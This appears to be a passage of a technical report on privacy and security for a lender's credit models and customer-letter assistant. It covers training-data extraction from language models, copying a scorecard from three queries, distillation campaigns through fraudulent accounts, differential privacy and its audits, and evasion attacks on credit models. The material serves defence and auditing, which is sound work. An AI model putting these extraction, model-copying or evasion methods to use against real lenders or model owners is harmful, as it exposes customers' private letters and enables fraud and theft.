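Earlier work by Carlini and others, cited by Al Sahili and colleagues, found that language models memorise more when they are larger, when a text occurs more often in training, and when the prompt contains more of the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found 240 extractable sequences from *The Great Gatsby* in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 535 in the 13-billion version and 4,324 in the 70-billion version. A lender whose assistant answers questions about repayment dates may not need the largest model,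 and a smaller one would probably memorise less.

Customers' letters often repeat the same details. Someone who disputed a charge for a year may have sent twenty letters, all with the same address, account number and description of her illness. Each extra pass through the data during fine-tuning shows the model every letter again.

Text that occurs only once in the training data can still be extracted. Al Sahili and colleagues tested 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model. They generated 20 possible endings for each passage and chose the most probable. With their best settings, the chosen ending was exactly right for 50.7% of passages. The passages come from an extraction contest, so the rate for ordinary text is probably much lower, and some of the passages may have had near-copies elsewhere in the data. The attack was simple, and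 ranking the endings with more elaborate membership scores hardly improved the results.

The lender's letters enter the model through fine-tuning, while all these experiments measured text from earlier training, so the lender can't rely on their rates and has to measure its own. The most similar published material is a set of emails by staff at Enron, a failed energy company. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Pythia models on these emails and found that the exact wording accounted for a much larger share of the extraction probability in larger models.

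Fine-tuning can also make a model output text it learned earlier. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If the same happens with letters, a new round of fine-tuning could make an old letter easier to extract. The lender should therefore repeat the test after each round and include letters from earlier rounds.

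Most of Cooper's paper warns about how such tests go wrong. It criticizes a 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That study counted any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 outputs per excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. A model can easily match five words of a passage after reading a summary of it. When the study fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, its measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, in an experiment it described as showing almost no extraction. Cooper helped to develop the rival measures and so has a stake in the dispute, but this result is hard to dismiss. However, the study also found single passages of several hundred words, which guessing can't explain. A tester at the lender would repeat the mistake by prompting the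 assistant with a summary of a customer's complaint and counting the familiar phrases in its reply.

### Copying a scorecard with three queries

Many lenders use a logistic scorecard as their default model. It multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta)}}$$

Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that anyone who receives exact probabilities can solve for the weights. The conversion to log-odds undoes the curve:

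$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

Each query gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the $d$ weights and the constant, so $d + 1$ suitable queries are enough.

Suppose a small scorecard predicts repayment from income ($x_1$, in tens of thousands of pounds) and missed payments in the past year ($x_2$). Someone trying to copy it submits data for three invented applicants.

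| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | 0 | 0.8022 | 1.4 |
| B | £40,000 | 0 | 0.9168 | 2.4 |
| C | £20,000 | 1 | 0.5498 | 0.2 |

A and B differ only in income, so $2w_1 = 1.0$ and $w_1 = 0.5$. A and C differ only by a missed payment, so $w_2 = -1.2$. For applicant A, $1.4 = 0.5 \times 2 + \beta$, so $\beta = 0.4$. The copier now has the whole model and needs no more queries. The queries must differ enough to determine every parameter. If C had also had no missed payments, the copier could not have found $w_2$.

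The copier needs 31 queries if there are thirty numerical fields. Fields such as employer or postcode need one input per category, so the total may be a few hundred. The competitor in the lender's threat model can send 20,000 queries.

Other kinds of model are harder to copy. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) notes that equation solving fails on decision trees. But a tree returns the same probability for everyone in a leaf, so a copier can change one field at a time and know he has reached another leaf when the probability changes. For a small neural network with 20 hidden units, *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives an average of 54,100 queries for a perfect copy. That is more queries than the competitor has, but he doesn't need a perfect copy, and the lender has set its limit at 95% agreement.

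### Copying from decisions and reasons

The lender returns only approve, decline or refer, which slows copying. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, attacks that don't see probabilities still succeed but need up to 100 times as many queries. A scorecard with thirty numerical fields would take up to about 3,100 queries, well within the competitor's 20,000.

In the small scorecard example, the copier uses the extra queries to find the income cutoffs. Suppose that the lender approves anyone with a repayment probability of at least 0.8 and declines everyone else. The copier invents an applicant with no missed payments and varies her income, halving the range that could contain the cutoff with each query. Ten queries narrow a range of £100,000 to about £100, with the cutoff near £19,700. Ten more, for an applicant with one missed payment, find a cutoff near £43,700. He now knows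 that the lender treats one missed payment like £24,000 less income, so he can predict every decision even though he can't recover the probabilities.

Reasons for a refusal can save an attacker most of the work of copying a lender's model. If the lender writes, "We would have approved you with an income of £43,700," one query reveals as much as ten would without reasons. A ranked list of reasons reveals less, but it still shows which fields counted most against a particular applicant. Vague reasons would slow the attacker down, but honest applicants need to know what to change. A lender could instead give exact figures only to applicants whose identity it has checked, and leave them out of quotations on comparison sites.

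A competitor with a copy of the lender's model can see which borrowers the lender accepts and at what risk, and offer the best of them a slightly lower rate. A fraud ring can use a copy to plan how to evade detection without sending the lender any suspicious applications.

### Distillation

To copy a language model, someone collects a large number of its answers and trains their own model on them, because nobody can solve for billions of parameters. Companies routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when an outsider does it without permission.

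AI companies described several such campaigns in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting its models' written reasoning and were combining several methods of generating and cleaning data, according to a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and China's government has rejected the accusations.

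Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might reach in ordinary use, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaigns. DQ Channels' *Anthropic flags industrial scale distillation attacks* reports that one network ran more than 20,000 of the accounts at once. A company has to recognise that the accounts belong together, and it may see only part of a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have therefore begun to share information about copying attempts, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

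Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, which would make each answer less useful to someone trying to copy the model. The estimate is early and comes from Anthropic itself, and a company can most easily count the copying it already knows how to detect.

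### What the controls are worth

The easiest control is to return less detailed answers. If the lender withholds probabilities, applicants lose little, and anyone trying to copy the model needs many more queries. Withholding the assistant's token probabilities blocks membership decoding altogether, but returning a short list of them doesn't. Chen and Shokri found that when the true token wasn't the model's top prediction, it was still among the top 20 about 80% of the time. The contractor with the model files can still read every probability.

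Query limits protect better against text extraction than against copying the model. A passage with a 0.001 probability of appearing on each attempt has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A daily cap on repeated prompts therefore protects letters that the model has memorised less strongly, but not those it reproduces on the first attempt. Copying is harder to limit because the lender can't cap a comparison site at 31 applications, or even 3,100, without losing the site's business.

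Monitoring can catch a copier whose invented applicants differ in one field or close in on a cutoff. But a copier can instead send realistic applications based on his own customers, because the equations work just as well with those. Honest borrowers also try several amounts and terms before they apply, so their queries can look like a copier's. Copiers of language models have also been buying logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the model's owner has nothing unusual to detect in those conversations.

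An output filter can compare each of the assistant's replies with the letters and block those that are too similar. It should allow for small edits, or it will miss the near-copies that the usual extraction test misses. Even then it will let paraphrases through, and a paraphrase can reveal that a customer is on dialysis as well as her own words can. The filter also needs its own searchable copy of the letters alongside a public-facing service, and intruders could steal that copy.

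Cleaning the letters before training protects against insiders as well as outsiders. The lender can remove names and account numbers and delete duplicates, including near-duplicates such as the twenty letters about one charge. Repetition increases memorisation, so deleting duplicates should reduce it, and doing so takes little work. But it doesn't protect a customer who wrote once, about something that happened to nobody else. To protect her, the lender has to limit how much any one letter can affect the model during training, as Google did when it trained its language model VaultGemma with differential privacy.

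## Training with differential privacy and checking that it works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of a computation's results. In training, that result is the finished model. Training is partly random, so the same records can produce many slightly different models. Suppose the lender trained its default model thousands of times with the self-employed diver's record and thousands of times without it. Under differential privacy, any kind of model would appear almost equally often in both sets of runs.

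Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the usual definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and every set $A$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 7.4 when it is 2. Delta (δ) allows rare exceptions to that limit and has to be tiny. A procedure that published each of the lender's 10,000 records with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, yet on average it would publish one customer's record.

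### The limit on membership inference

An attacker who wants to know whether the diver is in the training data looks at the model and says "member" or "not a member". Let $A$ be the set of models for which he says "member". If her record was in the data, the probability of getting such a model is his true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is his false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

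$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The guarantee holds against the likelihood-ratio attack and against attacks not yet invented, even if the attacker knows every other customer's record. No computation on the finished model alone can weaken it, so it also holds against the contractor with the model file and a competitor with unlimited queries.

| ε | Most members an attacker can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ignoring δ |
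|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 2.3 | 1% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

The lender's threat model sets a limit of 1% on the attack's true-positive rate at this false-positive rate, so the lender needs an ε of about 2.3 or less to prove that it meets the limit.

A larger ε may still help in practice, because the definition covers the worst possible dataset and record, and the usual proofs assume that the attacker can watch every step of training. Real attackers mostly see only the finished model. In tests reported in *Detectability without Interference* (2026), attacks on image models trained at ε = 10 demonstrated leakage that corresponded on average to an ε below 1. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* compared DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, with five defences that lack a formal proof. None of the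 five could compete with DP-SGD, even though the researchers had tuned it for accuracy and its formal guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. But these results cover only known attacks. Because the guarantee at ε = 8 rules out almost nothing, a lender that trains at that level has to rely on its membership tests.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step by limiting each record's gradient and then adding random noise.

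1. Sample a batch. Each of the $N$ records enters it with probability $q$, independently of the others, so the batch size varies around $qN$.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. Shorten any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$, the clipping norm, to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the total for each parameter.
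5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
6. Count the privacy spent so far, and stop when it reaches the limit.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\lambda}{qN}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Suppose the default model has two parameters, the expected batch size is 4, and both $C$ and $\sigma$ are 1.

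| Customer | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Nurse | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.51 | (0.5, −0.1) |
| Teacher | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Diver | (6, −8) | 10.00 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.6, −0.2). If the noise is (0.4, −0.6), the noisy total is (2.0, −0.8), and dividing by 4 gives (0.5, −0.2). With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.02. Ordinary training would have lowered the first by 0.175 and raised the second by 0.185, almost entirely because of the diver.

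Without the diver, the clipped total would have been (1.0, 0.6), which is one unit away from the total with her, (1.6, −0.2). *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) explains that the noise is proportional to $C$ because adding or removing one record can never move the total by more than $C$. Here the noise is as large as the diver's contribution, so someone who saw the noisy total couldn't tell whether she was in the batch.

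Each training step reveals a little about the data, and a program called a privacy accountant adds up these privacy losses. Random sampling greatly reduces them because the attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues calculate in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) that 10,000 steps with $q$ = 0.001 and $\sigma$ = 0.8 give an ε of 0.96 at a δ of one in a million. For the lender, batches would average ten customers, and each customer would be in about ten batches.

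### The lender's choices

The lender first has to choose whether to protect individual letters or whole customers. If it treats each letter as one record, a customer who wrote twenty letters gets much less protection than one who wrote once. Removing all her letters takes twenty removals, each of which can change a probability by up to a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. With ε = 1 per letter, her own ε is 20. To protect whole customers instead, the lender can sample customers rather than letters and clip the combined gradient of each customer's letters.

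Anyone reporting ε also has to define what it means for two datasets to differ by one record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists three definitions: adding or removing a record, replacing it with another, and replacing it with a blank. Replacing one record with another amounts to removing one and adding one, so the same ε typically means about twice as much protection under that definition as under the add-or-remove definition.

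A low clipping norm shrinks even ordinary customers' gradients and slows learning. Raising the norm preserves more of each gradient but requires more noise. The target ε, the sampling rate and the number of steps then determine the noise multiplier $\sigma$.

Larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient. According to *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026), this noise has a standard deviation of $C\sigma/m$ per parameter, where $m$ is the expected batch size. With the settings from Lebeda and colleagues' calculation, that is $0.08C$. Batches of 100 would cut it to $0.008C$, but each customer would then take part in ten times as many steps, so the lender would have to train for fewer steps or raise $\sigma$. An organisation with millions of records can use large batches and still sample each record rarely, but the lender can't do this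 with 10,000.

The total noise also grows with the number of parameters, because each one gets its own noise. At $0.08C$ per parameter, the noise in one step has a total length of about $0.45C$ for a scorecard with 31 parameters and $25C$ for a network with 100,000, while each customer's clipped gradient has a length of at most $C$. Some of this noise cancels out over many steps, and some falls on parameters that hardly affect the answers, but a small model is still a good starting point for the lender. For the assistant, the lender can freeze most of the parameters and train only a small added set.

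The lender can also build the assistant on a model that someone else trained on public text, and then it needs private training only for the letters. Google's report on its privately trained language model, *VaultGemma* (2025), warns that this approach leaves the original training data unprotected and can create a false sense of security. The lender can accept that if its letters enter only during fine-tuning, but its guarantee then covers only the letters.

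Clipping and noise reduce accuracy, and may reduce it more for some groups than for others. In the example, clipping shortened the diver's gradient by nine-tenths and left the clerk's unchanged. Under-represented groups tend to have higher losses, as Cresswell observes, so clipping is likely to reduce their influence most. Differential privacy also limits what a model can learn about a small group. If the lender has five divers, removing all five can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{5\varepsilon}$, again ignoring δ. At ε = 0.1 this factor is 1.65, so the model can learn very little that is true only of divers. The lender should compare accuracy by group before and after private training, and may have to send applicants from the smallest groups to a human underwriter.

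### VaultGemma and its re-test

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD from the beginning, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its Gemma 2 27B. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size, and GPT-2, a larger model from 2019. Neither had privacy protection. The scores are percentages.

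| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss is largest in general knowledge, much of which depends on facts that appear in few documents. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap when models wrote longer answers about science. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's factual claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer design and training recipe, so these comparisons probably overstate how much differential privacy reduces performance.

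Google's researchers ran the usual extraction test on VaultGemma, giving it 50-token openings from about a million training passages and comparing its output with the 50 tokens that followed. VaultGemma reproduced none of the endings, either exactly or within a 10% edit distance. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

This fits the guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. By the same calculation as for the twenty letters, the ε for a passage that appears seven times could be as high as 14.

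Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this gap in a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They gave VaultGemma the first half of 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt, and 9.8% with five attempts. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy, completed 10.9% on the first attempt. Part of that difference may come from Gemma 2 2B's larger size, since larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size but has a different recipe, completed 10.7%.

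The two tests don't contradict each other, because Google sampled its passages at random, and most of them probably occurred only once or a few times in VaultGemma's training data. Diwan and colleagues had no access to that data, so they couldn't check that their passages were in it. But VaultGemma correctly produced the second half of a long random-looking code, which it could hardly have guessed.

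They also tried 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details they could match to real people on the web. They couldn't confirm that these people were in the training data, and it is hard to say whether two is a lot without the same test on an ordinary model. The evidence about repeated text is much stronger, and is a reason for the lender to delete duplicate letters even if it trains with DP-SGD.

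### PrivTab and private tables

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivTab, a newer system that avoids private training on each table. PrivTab was trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. It reads a real table once and condenses it into a short summary, limiting each person's contribution and adding noise. All later predictions use the summary instead of the records, so the table's owner can make any number of predictions with no further loss of privacy.

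Alrawajfeh and colleagues state the guarantee as a single number, μ. It means that an attacker can do no better than someone trying to tell apart two bell curves whose means are μ standard deviations apart. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\right)$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper bound is 0.36% for μ = 0.4 and 0.64% for μ = 0.6. The lender could raise μ to about 0.76 and still meet its 1% limit.

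In tests on 33 datasets, PrivTab predicted better than logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained with differential privacy, when protection was strong (μ below about 0.6). The neural network caught up under weaker protection. PrivTab's advantage over the network was largest on small tables. Preparing PrivTab for a new table took about 10 milliseconds, while each of the other models needed minutes of training.

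The researchers also ran a likelihood-ratio attack on one set of medical records. Its accuracy on the most exposed record approached 100% against two ordinary tabular foundation models, but stayed much closer to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, against PrivTab.

PrivTab would suit a lender with 10,000 records, but the evidence so far comes from its developers. Preparing the data can also leak private information. In the main comparison, the developers scaled each column using its true mean and spread, which depend on private records. In a separate test on five datasets, they made this step private by asking a language model to guess each column's range from its public description. On four of the five, the results were about as good as with the true ranges.

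### How a guarantee fails

A lender can also undo its privacy guarantee by tuning. If it trains fifty private models with different clipping norms and keeps the one that does best on customers' records, the choice depends on those records. The simplest accounting multiplies ε by fifty, though better methods give a smaller increase. The lender can avoid the problem by choosing its settings on public loan data, or set aside part of its privacy budget for tuning, as Alrawajfeh and colleagues did when they chose step sizes for the two rival methods.

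A program may also not match its privacy proof. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They ran each program on two tables that differed by one record, replayed the same random results in both runs and looked for any other differences. One library removed extreme values from a table but then computed statistics from the original version. Another added no noise under certain settings, and a third used its privacy budget twice but counted it once. The researchers stopped at the first fault in each program, so the programs may contain others.

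A mismatch between batch sampling and privacy accounting can be just as serious. Many programs use fixed-size batches but calculate ε as if each record entered independently. In a fixed-size batch, adding one record pushes another out, so the total can change by two clipped gradients instead of one. For the settings that gave an ε of 0.96, Lebeda and colleagues found that fixed-size random batches give 15.26. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that cut oversized batches to fit in memory.

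In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that a common averaging step weakens the privacy guarantee. The usual proof covers the noisy total, but most programs then divide that total by the expected or actual batch size. The expected size depends on the number of records, so adding one record slightly changes the spread of the noise as well as its centre. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for models with more parameters, because an attacker has more noise from which to measure the spread.

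By a rough estimate, this could matter to the lender if it trains a large network, but not if it trains a small scorecard. One extra customer among 10,000 changes the spread of the noise by 0.01%. Over 10,000 steps, a scorecard with 31 parameters gives an attacker 310,000 samples of noise, enough to measure the spread only to within about 0.13%, which is far too coarse to detect that change. A network with a million parameters gives him ten billion samples and a precision of about 0.0007%, which is fine enough. However, he would have to see every update and know every other customer's record, so an outsider with only the finished model couldn't do it.

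Two papers published before Wang and colleagues' also identified the mismatch but gave it less weight. Lebeda and colleagues pointed out that using the true number of records violates the definition when that number is secret. They followed the common practice of treating it as public, and called a private estimate of it "only a small detail" when each record enters the batch independently. Cebere and colleagues found the fault in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, and considered it a violation for small datasets. Wang and colleagues say it can matter for large datasets too, but their case for this is theoretical, and their experiments covered only single training steps on datasets of up to six records.

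The lender can avoid the dispute by dividing by a fixed number that it chooses without looking at the data. Wang and colleagues' proof shows that the usual guarantee then holds.

### Auditing with planted records

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit can show that the true value is higher. The auditor invents a record, trains many models with it and many without it, and runs a membership attack on all of them. Rearranging the membership limit gives

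$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the attack detects the planted record in 600 of 1,000 models trained with it and wrongly reports it in 20 of 1,000 trained without it. The formula gives ln(0.60/0.02), or 3.4. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the first rate and the high end for the second, and gets about 2.9. If the lender claimed an ε of 2, its program or its proof contains an error.

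Training 2,000 models is feasible for scorecards but not for language models. In 2023, Steinke and others devised an audit that needs only one training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) both describe it.

1. Invent 1,000 unusual customers, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to add them to the training data.
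2. Train one model with the settings meant for real use.
3. Compute the loss on all 1,000.
4. Guess "in" for the 50 with the lowest losses and "out" for the 50 with the highest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses, and work out the smallest ε that could plausibly explain them.

Each invented customer has even odds of being in the training data. Differential privacy limits the model to shifting those odds by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so, ignoring δ, each guess is right with a probability of at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. This is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. If 95 of the 100 guesses are right, a claim of ε = 2 is hard to believe, because a result that good would occur less than 2% of the time if the claim were true.

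One-run audits save compute but often miss leakage. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited an image model with a theoretical ε of 8. Steinke's method gave a lower bound on ε of only 3.3, and a later method raised it to 4.7. Their own method reached 6.7 by comparing the full distributions of scores instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no guess. It requires the auditor to see the noisy gradient at every step, which the lender can arrange for its own models. At ε = 1, the audits in *Detectability without Interference* gave lower bounds close to zero, and results varied widely between runs, so a low result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

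Planted records that resemble ordinary customers leave little trace, so auditors use mislabelled records or, as in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), records that a program designs to be easy to detect. But a data-cleaning step may remove strange records before training. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, a defence filtered out about 75% of 500 mislabelled images, and the lower bound on ε fell substantially. The lender should check how many of its planted records survive cleaning, because their removal could make the model look more private than it is.

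The planted records should also match the unit of protection. To check a guarantee for whole customers, the lender would invent customers with twenty letters each, put a customer's random account number in all twenty, and include or leave out those letters as a group. It should run the audit on a separate copy of the model, because 500 invented borrowers would make up nearly 5% of the default model's training data and could distort real decisions.

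### Removing a record afterwards

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. The surest method is to delete the records and retrain from scratch. The lender can do this easily with a scorecard, but for a large language model it may cost too much. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters, and the lender then has to test for any remaining trace of the records by running the likelihood-ratio attack and checking that the deleted customer's results look like those of someone whose data was never used in training.

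Differential privacy limits the exposure of everyone in the data from the start, whereas unlearning helps people who ask for deletion. Unlearning also can't change a model file that the contractor has already copied. If he also obtains the new version, he may be able to work out whose record the lender removed by comparing the two. Training with differential privacy limits what he can learn from either file, but the customer's record still has a small influence on the model, so a lender that has promised to remove her record completely still has to retrain without it.

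## Testing a credit or fraud model against manipulated inputs

A loan-default model that reveals nothing about its training records can still approve people who will never repay. To test for evasion, the lender takes past applications whose outcomes it knows, changes them as an attacker might, and counts how often the model's decision changes. Most methods for finding such changes come from research on images, where a program can alter any pixel slightly and still produce a valid image. A loan application has fields with meanings, rules that link them, and entries the applicant can't change. A test that ignores these constraints can make a model look much weaker or much safer than it is.

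### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method changes a record in one step:

$$x' = x + r \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

As before, $L$ is the loss and $r$ the perturbation budget. The gradient here shows how a small increase in each field of the application, not in each parameter, changes the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every field moves up or down by exactly $r$.

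Suppose a lender uses the two-field scorecard from the copying example, and applicant C, who earns £20,000 and has missed one payment, is going to default. Her repayment probability of 0.55 is below the cutoff of 0.8, so the lender declines her. With income in tens of thousands of pounds and $r$ = 0.7, the attack raises her income to £27,000 and lowers her missed payments to 0.3. Her probability rises to just over 0.80, so the lender approves her.

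The applicant can't have 0.3 missed payments, and she can't edit her credit history anyway. If she changes only her income, the same step moves the model's output to 0.63, and she would have to claim about £43,700 to get the loan. The budget also allows very different changes in the two fields, equal to £7,000 of income or most of a missed payment.

One step is enough for a scorecard because its gradient always points the same way. A neural network's gradient changes as the record moves, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

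$$x^{(k+1)} = P_r\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_r$ moves any field that has gone over budget back to the limit.

### When the fields have to agree

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for a table into four kinds. Some fields can't change, each field has upper and lower limits, each has a type, and some fields depend on others. Categories need particular care because a model usually receives each one as several columns. The purpose of a loan, for example, has one column per purpose, with a 1 in the right column and a 0 in the rest. A gradient step can easily change these values to 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for a holiday.

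Instalments are a good example of fields that depend on others. For an amount $A$ at a monthly interest rate $i$ over $n$ months, the instalment is

$$M = A \cdot \frac{i(1+i)^n}{(1+i)^n - 1}$$

A loan of £10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of £332.14. Suppose a smaller loan and a smaller instalment both lower the predicted risk. If an attack program changes them separately, to £9,000 and £310, the lender's system rejects the record, because a £9,000 loan on these terms costs £298.93 a month. If the program sets the instalment to £298.93 after changing the amount, the record is valid.

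A rule that rejects records whose instalment doesn't match the loan amount will stop a badly written attack program, but it won't stop a real applicant. The applicant enters the amount and the lender's software calculates the instalment, so the two match. A tester who counts rejected records as evidence of safety is therefore measuring flaws in the attack program. Credit studies still leave such rules out of their attacks. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a 2026 study of peer-to-peer loans, acknowledges that its gradient attacks don't fully encode them.

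CAPGD, an attack by Simonetto and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss it maximizes, and after each step it recalculates any field that the others determine. It also halves its step size when progress stalls. They tested it on about 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, with ten rules linking fields and 19 fields frozen because Lending Club controls them. They attacked only bad loans that the model had correctly flagged. One neural network's accuracy on the test loans fell from 68.3% to 0.2% and another's from 67.4% to 6.3%, but a third's fell only from 66.4% to 55.5%.

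The gradient attack CAPGD failed against all five networks on botnet traffic data. When Simonetto and colleagues followed it with a slower search that doesn't use gradients, one network's accuracy fell from 96.1% to zero. A failed gradient attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Attacking trees without gradients

Boosted decision trees, which many banks use for fraud and credit, have no useful gradient, because a small change in an input such as income usually leaves an applicant in the same leaf, with the same predicted risk. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, gives the missing gradient as a reason to include trees in a defence. But *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attributes the high susceptibility of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, to random search to this same stepped structure. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened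 and Augmented Predictors* (2026) also describes earlier work that used optimisation to find minimal changes that fool random forests and boosted trees.

Black-box attacks replace the gradient with queries:

- Square Attack changes random groups of fields and keeps a change if the model's score moves the right way.
- HopSkipJump needs only decisions. It starts from a record that already gets the decision the attacker wants and moves it towards the original without losing that decision.
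- MOEVA, the search that Simonetto and colleagues added to CAPGD, breeds new records from earlier ones. As *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains, its aims include keeping the changes small and satisfying the rules.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measures a change to an input by its cost to the attacker. Its search tries every permitted change to one field, picks the one that improves the score most per dollar, and repeats. If a new email address costs $0.20 and improves the score by 0.04, the search picks it over a $10 phone number that improves the score by 0.3.

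Researchers estimated what an attacker would pay to change details in a set of home-loan applications. Changing an email detail or the hour of the application would cost $0.10, a new SIM card $10, temporarily transferring a car $100 and a fake diploma $1,000. To raise an outside credit score, the attacker would pay someone with perfect credit $10,000 to share an account, which the researchers assumed would halve the gap to the top score. These prices are rough guesses, but a defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs.

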